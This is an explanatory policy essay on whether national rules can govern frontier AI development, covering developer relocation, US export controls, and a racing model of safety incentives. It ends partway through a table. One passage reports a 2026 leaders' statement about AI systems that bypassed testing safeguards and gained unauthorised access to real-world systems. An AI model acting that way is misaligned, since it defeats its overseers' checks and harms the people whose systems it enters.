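# Regulating AI development and AI application: what national rules can achieve and where international standards are needed

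## Two things a government can regulate, and the argument about them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad groups. Application regulation, also called use regulation, sets rules for what people and organisations do with AI, such as whether an employer may let software sort job applications, what a hospital must check before it relies on an automated diagnosis, and when the police may run a face through a database. Development regulation sets rules for how the companies that build AI models train, test and secure them, and how they use them in-house. Most of the dispute over development regulation concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

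Public debate often fails to distinguish rules on developing AI from rules on using it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI, and the press called them all "AI legislation". The distinction matters because a country may have much more power over use than over development. A hospital or police force is in the country whose law it must obey, whereas a developer may be abroad or able to move, and competes with companies under other governments. A common argument is therefore that a country acting alone can do a good deal about how people use AI but rather little about how companies build it, so rules on development should be international.

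### One model, from training to a rejected job application

An imaginary developer (the company that trains a model) has its head office in San Francisco and a data centre in Texas. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. Training uses compute, or processing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier training run may take more than 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years, so the developer divides the work among many chips. At full speed, 20,000 of them would finish in just under two months. Training on this scale therefore happens in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and that a government can locate.

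Legislators can use training compute to decide which developers a law covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two US House members introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governments can also act earlier by regulating chips, but this involves other countries. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories need.

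When the training run ends, the weights sit on the developer's servers in the United States. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and may use it to work on the company's own code. A rule at this stage can require particular tests, written records of the results, protection of the weights against theft, or prompt reports of serious incidents. Things can go wrong before any customer has the model. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by 22 political leaders in September 2026, refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

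A developer can release a model in two ways. It may keep the weights and sell access over the internet, in which case it can still refuse customers, change the model or switch it off. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model, and it then cannot recall the copies people have saved. Either way, release takes place in the United States and in every country with users. The US government can require tests before release, or a licence before the developer sends the model abroad (an export control). A customer's government can set a market-access rule, which is a condition that a product must meet for sale in that country, wherever its maker built it. That condition may concern how the developer tested the model months earlier, so a rule on sale can also regulate development.

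A software firm in Toronto then buys access to the model and builds it into a tool that ranks job applications. The firm is a deployer because it puts the model to use in a product. Canada and each country where the firm sells the tool can require it to check the tool for discrimination or to keep records. An essay on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) similarly divides countries into developer states, primarily the United States and China, and deployer states, whose businesses adapt existing models. The line between developing and deploying is not sharp, since if the Toronto firm downloaded an open-weight model and trained it further on its own data, it would be doing some of a developer's work in Canada.

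Finally, an employer in Madrid uses the tool and turns down an applicant. Spanish employment and equality law applies because the employer and the applicant are both in Spain, regardless of where the developer trained the model. If the employer had been in Chicago, an Illinois law on discriminatory AI in hiring would have applied instead.

Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a limit on chips or compute restricts medical research as well as weapons work. A rule on use can distinguish between them, but someone has to monitor use, and courts need a defendant they can identify and reach. Many harmful uses, such as criminal impersonation and cyberattacks, are already illegal, as an article on the legal website Lawfare notes. The case for also regulating development rests largely on actors whom these laws reach poorly or too late: foreign adversaries, anonymous attackers, and possibly AI systems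 that act without human direction.

American politicians already draw this line in draft legislation. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of non-binding recommendations, asked Congress to bar the states from governing AI development. It called development "inherently interstate", as quoted in *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. States would keep their generally applicable laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave state rules for deployers and users alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or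 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed that stricter state laws on developers should survive too. This is the dispute over national and international rules on a smaller scale, except that no legislature can bind all countries the way Congress can bind all fifty states.

### Laws, technical standards and treaties

People who call for "international standards" on AI can mean different things. A law binds the people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and a court or regulator can punish those who break it. A technical standard is a written specification or procedure that experts agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies may ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. A treaty is an agreement that binds the states that join it. A government must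 usually pass its own law before the treaty's obligations apply to developers.

The same requirement can take all of these forms in turn. Suppose ISO publishes a voluntary procedure for testing whether a model can break into computer networks. Spain then passes a law requiring developers to run the test before their models can be sold there. Later, forty governments sign a treaty in which each promises to pass a law like Spain's, and as they do, more developers have to run the same test.

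Proposals differ over which of these forms governments should mainly rely on. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* argues for national laws that follow ISO's technical standards, so that countries with few regulators need not write complex rules themselves. It also argues that access to a market should depend on auditable records of how a developer trained and tested its model. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) quotes the White House's advice that Congress should rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards instead of creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

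A statement by heads of government is weaker than any of these. The leaders' call of September 2026 binds nobody, creates no UN agency and sets no technical thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. In the argument below, "international standards" means any requirement on developers that several countries share, whether as a technical standard, a common legal rule or a treaty term.

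### The argument in four steps

1. Developers can relocate. A company that dislikes one country's rules on development can move the work to another country.
2. A domestic rule does not bind competitors in other countries, who carry on as before.
3. So a domestic rule on development changes little worldwide.
4. So international standards matter more than domestic rules on development.

Steven Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the distinction between use and development and of the first three steps. Koonin is a senior fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science. He does not object to rules on use, which he considers feasible and already under way. His examples include the European Union's AI Act, although that law also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. He argues that people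 who treat "regulate AI" as a single project make development rules seem feasible when only use rules are.

Koonin makes the point about relocation in reply to a proposal that officials should supervise AI companies the way bank examiners supervise banks. He answers that banks cannot escape their supervisors because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". The last two presumably mean spreading the work over several places and publishing the model, which puts it beyond any one supervisor's control. Koonin names no company that has done any of this to escape a rule. *Radical Optionality*, an essay that weighs the precautionary approach to AI, makes the milder claim that overly restrictive rules risk driving development to places with less oversight. Choosing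 a location to come under weaker rules is usually called regulatory arbitrage.

Koonin writes that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions pursue frontier development, using published methods and hardware that anyone can buy or rent. *The White House Unblocks AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a newspaper version of the argument, adds that the actors of greatest concern are state-sponsored programmes outside any Western framework and open-source researchers around the world. The essay on the Oxford Law Blogs, however, says that the companies with the most advanced systems are based mainly in the United States, China, France and very few other states. The two accounts are compatible only if Koonin's dozens of nations include some whose models are capable but well short of the best.

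Koonin concludes from relocation and competition that no jurisdiction acting alone can limit which capabilities exist. He still wants the United States to require frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a designated government body. He thinks this would make developers more accountable at home but would not restrain development elsewhere.

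How much "little" means in step 3 depends on quantities that the first two steps don't specify. Leakage is the share of an activity suppressed in one country that reappears in another. If a rule prevents ten risky training runs at home and nine take place abroad instead, leakage is 90% and the world has one fewer risky run. If three take place abroad, it has seven fewer. Relocation and competition both raise leakage, but a country might face plenty of one and hardly any of the other. Timing also matters. If the regulating country has a one-year lead over foreign developers, a capability that a rule holds back at home may still arrive from abroad, but later than it would have without the rule.

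Some policymakers go further and infer from foreign competition that a country should dismantle its own safety rules to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues against it. The four steps do not depend on this belief. A rule could have little effect worldwide and still be worth having for its effects at home.

Moving from step 3 to step 4 requires an unstated assumption that international rules would work better than domestic ones. For that to be true, enough states would have to join, keep their word and let others check. Koonin doubts they would, so he stops at step 3. He argues that inspectors would have too little to inspect, and that states abandon agreements once the disadvantages of keeping them become clear. He also predicts that oncologists and farmers would object, because limits on AI development would require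 countries to give up better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and faster drug discovery, whereas nuclear agreements required them to give up weapons of mass destruction. He calls a comprehensive treaty futile but favours narrow agreements where the harm is severe and the benefits forgone are small, for instance on AI-assisted design of biological weapons or AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems.

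### Three positions

Those who accept all four steps want governments to act internationally. The President of the Republic of Finland's text contains three requests. Companies should submit to mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they deploy a model. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Hindustan Times' list of signatories at the launch did not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

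Supporters differ over how much other countries can achieve without the United States and China. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, proposes three layers: binding national law where the frontier companies operate, internationally agreed thresholds that trigger tests, and inspections for only the most capable systems. The article argues that this arrangement cannot succeed unless China joins, because China is the only country besides the United States that can build frontier models. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to join EU members in requiring testing and audits for entry to their combined markets.

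A second camp holds that neither national law nor international agreement can restrain AI development, and that governments should put their effort elsewhere. Koonin would harden critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attack, develop ways to detect and counter hostile systems, and fund research into how models work. He would also make American leadership at the frontier a goal in itself. He reasons that if capable AI is coming whatever any one country does, it matters a great deal who builds it and how openly. In his view, a rule that slows Western companies more than others would give up that leadership.

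The remaining camp rejects step 3, at least for the country where the leading developers are, arguing that domestic law there already has, or could have, broad reach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, as American law has long regulated banks and insurers, instead of regulating particular models or uses. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, directly contradict Koonin by arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* makes the boldest claim in its title, that Washington is already doing what the four-step argument treats as largely beyond a single government's power.

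## Whether a frontier developer can move to another country

Koonin writes that an AI company could relocate to escape its supervisors, but he does not list what it would have to take with it. A frontier developer needs chips, contracts for buildings and electricity, specialist staff, money, and the weights of its models, whereas a small software firm needs little more than laptops and a bank account. The developer can escape a rule by moving only if it gets enough of these out of the country to keep building frontier models, and if the government it leaves loses control over whatever stays behind. The United States is the obvious test case because it has most of the leading developers and much of their hardware.

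### What would have to move

Chips are the hardest thing for a frontier developer to move. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a frontier company would have to ship millions of them, whereas smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand. Many of the chips also belong to other companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the data centres, and Redwood Research believes that almost all of their AI data centres are in the United States, though it found no good estimate of where each developer's compute is. A developer that rents chips cannot take them abroad. It would have to find similar capacity in another country, where its competitors are looking too.

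Long contracts largely prevent a developer that rents its computing capacity from walking away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential prospectus, reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If Anthropic left the United States, it would still owe money for the American part of this capacity while paying for a replacement elsewhere.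 It also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and would then have more to leave behind.

Individual staff can move much more easily. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour mention Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start an AI company in France, and researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta who went to Chinese companies or founded their own. But when a researcher leaves, the rule still binds the old employer, which hasn't moved. Moving the company means persuading hundreds or thousands of people to go at about the same time, and some would presumably rather change employer than country. Redwood Research doubts that the knowledge individuals take with them would be enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

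A company can move money across borders easily unless a government objects. If the US government objected, the company could lose its American investors and bank accounts. It could also lose access to essentially every large international bank, because these banks want to keep doing business in the United States. Paying salaries would then become difficult.

A developer's model weights are physically the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A company that arrived abroad with the drive and few chips could run the model for some customers, but it could not train a competitive successor. Taking the drive abroad might also be illegal.

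### Whether Washington could stop a departure

Redwood Research argues that the US president could block a frontier company's exit with existing powers, and probably would. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require licences to export certain goods, software and technology, including advanced AI chips. A company that ships its own chips to its own new building abroad is exporting them, even though it sells nothing, so the government could refuse the licence. It could also press chip makers, which depend on American equipment and software, to stop supplying the company after it left. This second measure may matter more, since a developer must keep buying newer chips to stay at the frontier.

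The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers much of the rest. Once a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, he can block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A company moving abroad would almost certainly deal with foreign landlords, banks or investors. Redwood Research therefore expects the president could freeze the transfer of its funds, equipment and intellectual property, including weights. Neither power requires a new vote in Congress, and violating either kind of order is a crime. Nationalising the company would be much harder, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress's consent.

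In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research argues that tariffs are taxes, whereas an order barring a developer from leaving would be an outright restriction. That seems right, because the ruling did not remove the president's power under the act to "block, prohibit, or restrict" certain foreign-related transactions, as summarised in The National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026).

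It is less clear that an American company leaving because it dislikes American law is a foreign threat. Redwood Research thinks that presidents and courts have read the phrase broadly enough to include frontier capabilities leaving US control. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and a federal judge relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when he suspended a ban on TikTok downloads. A departing developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too. It might lose, but the case could take months.

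Redwood Research's claim that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal is weaker. Before June 2026, no export restriction covered access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Biden administration had written a rule on model weights, but the next administration declined to enforce it. The government would therefore have needed a new order to keep the weights in the country.

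On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau that runs export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos requirement after two weeks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

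Mayer Brown, a law firm, doubts that the order had a sound legal basis. For years the department had held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. These doubts would help a relocating developer less than they help the customer, because sending a weights file to a new head office in another country is a transfer in the ordinary sense, unlike typing questions into a model from Toronto. The June order was also aimed at the misuse of particular models. A president trying to stop a company from leaving would need a broader order, but could start with a similar letter.

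The legal power exists at least for chips, and probably for money and weights, but a president must also want to use it. Sceptics doubt that the Trump administration would stop a developer from moving to Canada, since it has allowed American chip companies to sell to China and to supply data centres in the Middle East. Redwood Research agrees that the administration has been lenient but thinks the cases differ. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States and make other countries rely on American suppliers, while a developer's departure does neither. The government can also stop chip sales later if AI becomes more important strategically, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

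These are good reasons to expect a president to resist, but every large data centre built abroad is one more place where a departing developer could rent computing power. Redwood Research answers that such a developer would still depend on a chip supply chain that the United States can restrict, and that the United States has put pressure on allies before, for example by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. A smaller ally might therefore be a poor refuge. Canada has skilled researchers and electricity, but its economy is closely tied to that of the United States.

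Another reply is that a developer could move its head office to Europe and keep renting American data centres. Redwood Research would not count this as an escape, since the US government could still give orders to the data-centre owners. That is true if the company wants to escape US control altogether, but the move might be enough if it only wants to avoid a law that applies to companies with American headquarters.

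Relocation is a much stronger objection to a rule in a country that depends on American hardware and capital than to the same rule in the United States. Britain or Canada could pass a strict rule on frontier development, but neither has comparable control over the chip supply chain or the world's banks. If a developer left London for San Francisco, the US government would have no obvious reason to send it back.

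### Leaving in part

A company can try to avoid a rule without leaving the country entirely. It can train a model abroad, set up a foreign subsidiary, move to another US state or publish the model's weights. Whether any of these works depends largely on how legislators word the rule.

If the imaginary San Francisco developer rented a data centre in Malaysia for its next training run, a law on training "within the United States" would no longer apply to that run, but a law on developers with American head offices, or on models offered to American customers, still would. The Malaysian site would also need chips, and Stanislav Kazanov, a consultant interviewed in Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, points out that the computers in a foreign data centre need US permission to leave the United States. Washington therefore keeps some influence over training abroad, even where its rules on training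 apply only within the country.

A foreign subsidiary is a separate company under local law, so a carelessly written statute might not cover it. But legislators can make a parent company responsible for what its subsidiaries do, and American courts can fine the parent as long as its directors, bank accounts and main customers are in the United States. The developer can escape this responsibility only by giving up control of the subsidiary, which means selling or giving away part of its business.

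Moving between US states is far easier than moving abroad. A developer can leave its chips where they are and keep its bank accounts, and it needs no export licence. This makes a threat to leave California for Texas much more believable than a threat to leave the United States for Canada. But the move might not free the developer from California's rules if they apply to any developer that does business in the state.

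A developer can publish a model's weights without moving to another country. This is the only partial exit that puts the model permanently out of the government's reach, because nobody can recall the copies, though the government can still punish the developer for breaking a rule. Publishing is expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access, since anyone with enough hardware could then offer the same model more cheaply. It costs much less if the company makes its money from something else.

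### What companies have threatened and done

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, and would cease operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September it announced an office in Dublin. Altman was threatening to withdraw a product from European customers, although people often cite his remark as a threat to relocate. The prospect of withdrawal may frighten a regulator, but OpenAI was building its models in the United States, so leaving the EU would not have moved their development.

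The California case is closer to relocation. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if officials obstructed the company's restructuring. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the state's attorney general was examining whether the new structure would protect the charity's assets. The company denied planning to move. In October the attorney general allowed the restructuring with conditions, and Altman said he had made clear that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The dispute was about charity law and had little to do with how OpenAI trains or tests models.

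Anthropic had a stronger reason to look abroad in 2026, because the US Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen limits on military and surveillance uses of its models. In April British officials were preparing to attract the company with proposals for a larger London office and a second stock-market listing, according to The News International's *Britain woos Anthropic after US defence clash*. Neither proposal would have moved the head office or the training of models. Anthropic responded to the designation by challenging it in an American court, where it won temporary relief. In October it filed for a share offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

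Some companies have left Norway. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* links the departures to the government's plan to adopt the EU's AI Act, but most of the companies gave reasons other than regulation. Gelato, a start-up worth $1 billion, said it was moving to Sweden to escape Norwegian taxes. The robotics firm 1X blamed tax laws that made it hard to hire foreign engineers when it left for Silicon Valley. Consigli, which makes AI for the construction industry, went to Britain for a more open business culture. Only Cognite, the country's largest AI firm, had regulation among its reasons. It moved to the United States for faster growth away from what the article calls Europe's "sluggish, regulated market".

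Abelia, a Norwegian trade association, said that several early-stage companies were considering Britain because of its lighter regulation, though it also mentioned better access to capital. The worry is reasonable, since a start-up has few chips and contracts to leave behind. But Bram Timmermans of the Norwegian School of Economics expected the AI rules to make little difference, because few Norwegian firms develop fundamental technology and most build applications for industries such as oil and fishing. Any departures would therefore be poor evidence of how rules affect frontier developers. Companies that left would also have to meet the EU's requirements if they later wanted to sell there. Meanwhile, OpenAI was planning a large data centre in Norway.

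The most instructive case is Manus, a company that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as building a website. Manus developed its first products in China, took money from a US venture firm in April 2025 and then moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's government began a review in January 2026. In March it summoned two of the founders to Beijing and did not let them leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (Lim, 2026). On 27 April the government ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

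Neither Manus's headquarters nor its buyer, Meta, was in China, but IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that Beijing based its authority on where the technology had originated. Accounts differ on how much of the company had left China. Lim writes that Manus reportedly relocated its core team and shed staff in China, whereas IBTimes UK, citing The New York Times, says that its development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it, which would mean that Manus had moved little more than its registration.

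Either way, the order worked. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that by June Meta had barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, and in August Manus announced that it would become independent again. Duncan Clark, who chairs a consultancy on China, said of founders: "if you start in China, you stay in China". That slightly overstates the lesson, because the order cancelled the sale but not the earlier move to Singapore. Manus had also left to reach American money and foreign markets, not because of any rule on AI safety. Still, the case shows that a determined government can act against a company after it has moved, through founders who come when summoned and through the government's claim to technology developed at home. A government with more respect for due process might be unable to use some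 of these methods.

### Data centres after the elections of November 2026

Data-centre construction is moving abroad more than companies are, though less than some headlines implied. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The next day, Google announced it would invest $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028, partly for new data-centre campuses. In an article on the election results, Sunnucks presented the two events together as a push for AI construction to leave the country.

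The order of events doesn't support that reading of Google's plan. On 2 November, before any votes were counted, Google had already disclosed $160 million for a related water project and its first Malaysian campus was operating, according to Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026). The new money extends a $2 billion programme from 2024. Google said it was investing because of growing demand in Malaysia, and ASCII.jp's *グーグル、マレーシアのAIインフラに150億ドル投資へ* says explicitly that the American results did not cause the company to shift the investment. The plan also includes a reservoir, a treatment plant and more than a gigawatt of clean energy, which take time to arrange.

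Anthropic's share-offering documents are better evidence that opposition at home affects where developers build. In the documents, filed eight days before the vote, the company wrote that opponents of data centres had become better organised and more coordinated across jurisdictions. It said it was expanding its network abroad to depend less on the United States, where most of its data centres are, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. It was guarding against moratoriums, power failures and changes in regulation. A speaker on 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes interviews on AI, gave similar motives but expected developers to spread out only if they could build abroad quickly and reasonably efficiently.

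How much construction will leave the United States is uncertain. Sunnucks cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which moratoriums could delay as many as 45% of planned US data centres. But delayed projects need not move abroad, and many of the new measures are narrow. Some apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, others last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Kazanov expects cloud companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power supply before they go abroad. He thinks they will keep the computers that answer American users' requests nearby, and that training is more likely to move. Arnold Platz, who runs an AI recycling firm in Hungary, calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus". Much of this is consultants' opinion, and some of the consultants have local interests. Platz, for example, recommends Hungary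 and Poland.

The measures also had aims other than safer models. Voters were worried about electricity, water, noise and land, so the shift is evidence about what happens when a country restricts construction. Leahy and Alfour use this to argue against a national ban on new data centres as a safety policy. They write that companies could build in places such as the United Arab Emirates or spend the money on algorithms that get more out of existing hardware. They instead want an international prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

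A Google data centre in Selangor still belongs to an American company, and a US law on how Google trains and tests its models could apply there. Google must also satisfy the Malaysian government. Asked about environmental concerns, Malaysia's prime minister said his government had imposed conditions and Google had accepted them. But if developers keep building abroad for ten years, Redwood Research's point that they depend on hardware inside the United States will weaken, and the US government will have to rely more on its control over new chips and its power over the companies themselves.

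### How much of a rule's effect leaks away

Suppose a rule removes an amount *R* of risky activity at home and an amount *A* reappears abroad because of it. The leakage rate is

L = A / R

and the net reduction worldwide is R − A, or R × (1 − L).

In a hypothetical example, a country bans a dangerous kind of training run and prevents 100 runs at home. Companies move 60 of those runs abroad, so leakage is 60% and the world has 40 fewer runs.

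The result changes if activity abroad is more dangerous, perhaps because the host country has no inspectors or the new site has poor security. Let each unit abroad carry *k* times the risk of a unit at home. The change in total risk is then

k × A − R

With *k* equal to 2, the 60 units abroad carry as much risk as 120 units at home. The rule therefore removes 100 units of risk at home and adds 120 abroad, so total risk rises by 20. The break-even point is *k* = 1/*L*, or about 1.67 here. If only 10% of the activity leaked, each unit abroad would have to be more than ten times as dangerous for the rule to do net harm.

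Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, where a carbon price in one region may push factories or their customers elsewhere, a shift known as leakage. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012) compared a dozen economic models of emission cuts by a group of mainly rich countries. In these simulations, leakage offset between 5% and 19% of the cuts, with an average of 12%. Using actual trade data, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system had caused leakage in European manufacturing. But Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon contained in countries' imports from countries without such targets by around 8%.

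The low figures arose partly because carbon prices were often modest and the EU gave free permits to industries that might otherwise have left. Leakage could be higher for AI, because cement is expensive to ship while a model's answers travel over the internet at almost no cost. On the other hand, no government treats a cement works as a strategic asset that it must keep in the country. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, so *k* for the gas is 1. For a training run, *k* depends on who carries it out, how well they guard the weights and whether anybody checks their work. Nobody appears to have measured either *k* or *L* for a rule on AI development.

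## What happens when competitors abroad are not bound by the rule

A rule on development can lose some of its effect even if no developer moves abroad, because a developer in Beijing can keep training while its American competitors run the required tests. If it overtakes them, the dangerous model still gets built, by a company the rule doesn't cover. Even before that happens, the fear of being overtaken can lead American companies to take fewer precautions and American officials to demand fewer.

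### Why close competitors take fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this fear into a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

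A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In one example, two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, its score would be −0.2, and the follower could beat it with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader would then do better to cut its own safety level, and the two would keep cutting in turn. The cuts stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.2, because the follower could then win only with a safety level below zero. At that point the leader wins,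 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

More generally, if the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*, the follower must accept a safety level of *s* − Δ to win, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader settles on that safety level, up to a maximum of 1. A closer rival therefore makes the leader less careful. With a lead of 0.6 in the example, the chance of disaster would be 40%. With the original lead of 0.2 but half the enmity, it would be 60%.

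Adding teams usually raises the danger too. The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and with more teams the top two tend to be closer together. If µ and *e* are both 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A larger µ lowers the risk because capability counts for more and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

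Ignorance turns out to be safer than knowledge. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety level. Cutting it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance at

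*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

again up to a maximum of 1. With µ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

However, extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. AI developers are probably closer to the case in which every team knows the others' capabilities, because public benchmarks rank their models. But developers can still hide how good their unreleased models are.

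The model contains no government, but one is easy to add to the two-team example. If the leader's country requires complete safety, the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%. A weaker rule that requires only 0.3 does harm, because the follower then wins with just under 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%. In both cases the leader's country loses the race. With *e* at 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster, so its government might reject a strict rule that would make the world much safer.

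These percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and the only benefit of precautions to a team is a lower risk of disaster. It also fixes each team's capability in advance, so a follower learns nothing from the leader. This last assumption matters a great deal when applying the model to American and Chinese developers.

### The lead as time for caution

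A country that is ahead can slow down to be more careful, but it has less time to do so if its competitors keep advancing.

Suppose that without a rule both sides improve at the same speed, so the lead stays constant. A rule then delays the leader by *d* months. The follower would normally make *d* months of progress in that time, but a share *f* of its progress depends on copying the leader, which has produced nothing new to copy. The lead therefore shrinks by *d* × (1 − *f*):

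remaining lead = lead − *d* × (1 − *f*)

If the lead is 5 months, the delay is 6 months and *f* is 0.5, the follower gains 3 months and the leader is still 2 months ahead. These values are assumed. The table keeps the lead at 5 months and varies *f*.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on copying (*f*) | Lead left after a 6-month delay | Longest delay before the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
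| 0 | −1 month (the follower is ahead) | 5 months |
| 0.25 | 0.5 months | 6.7 months |
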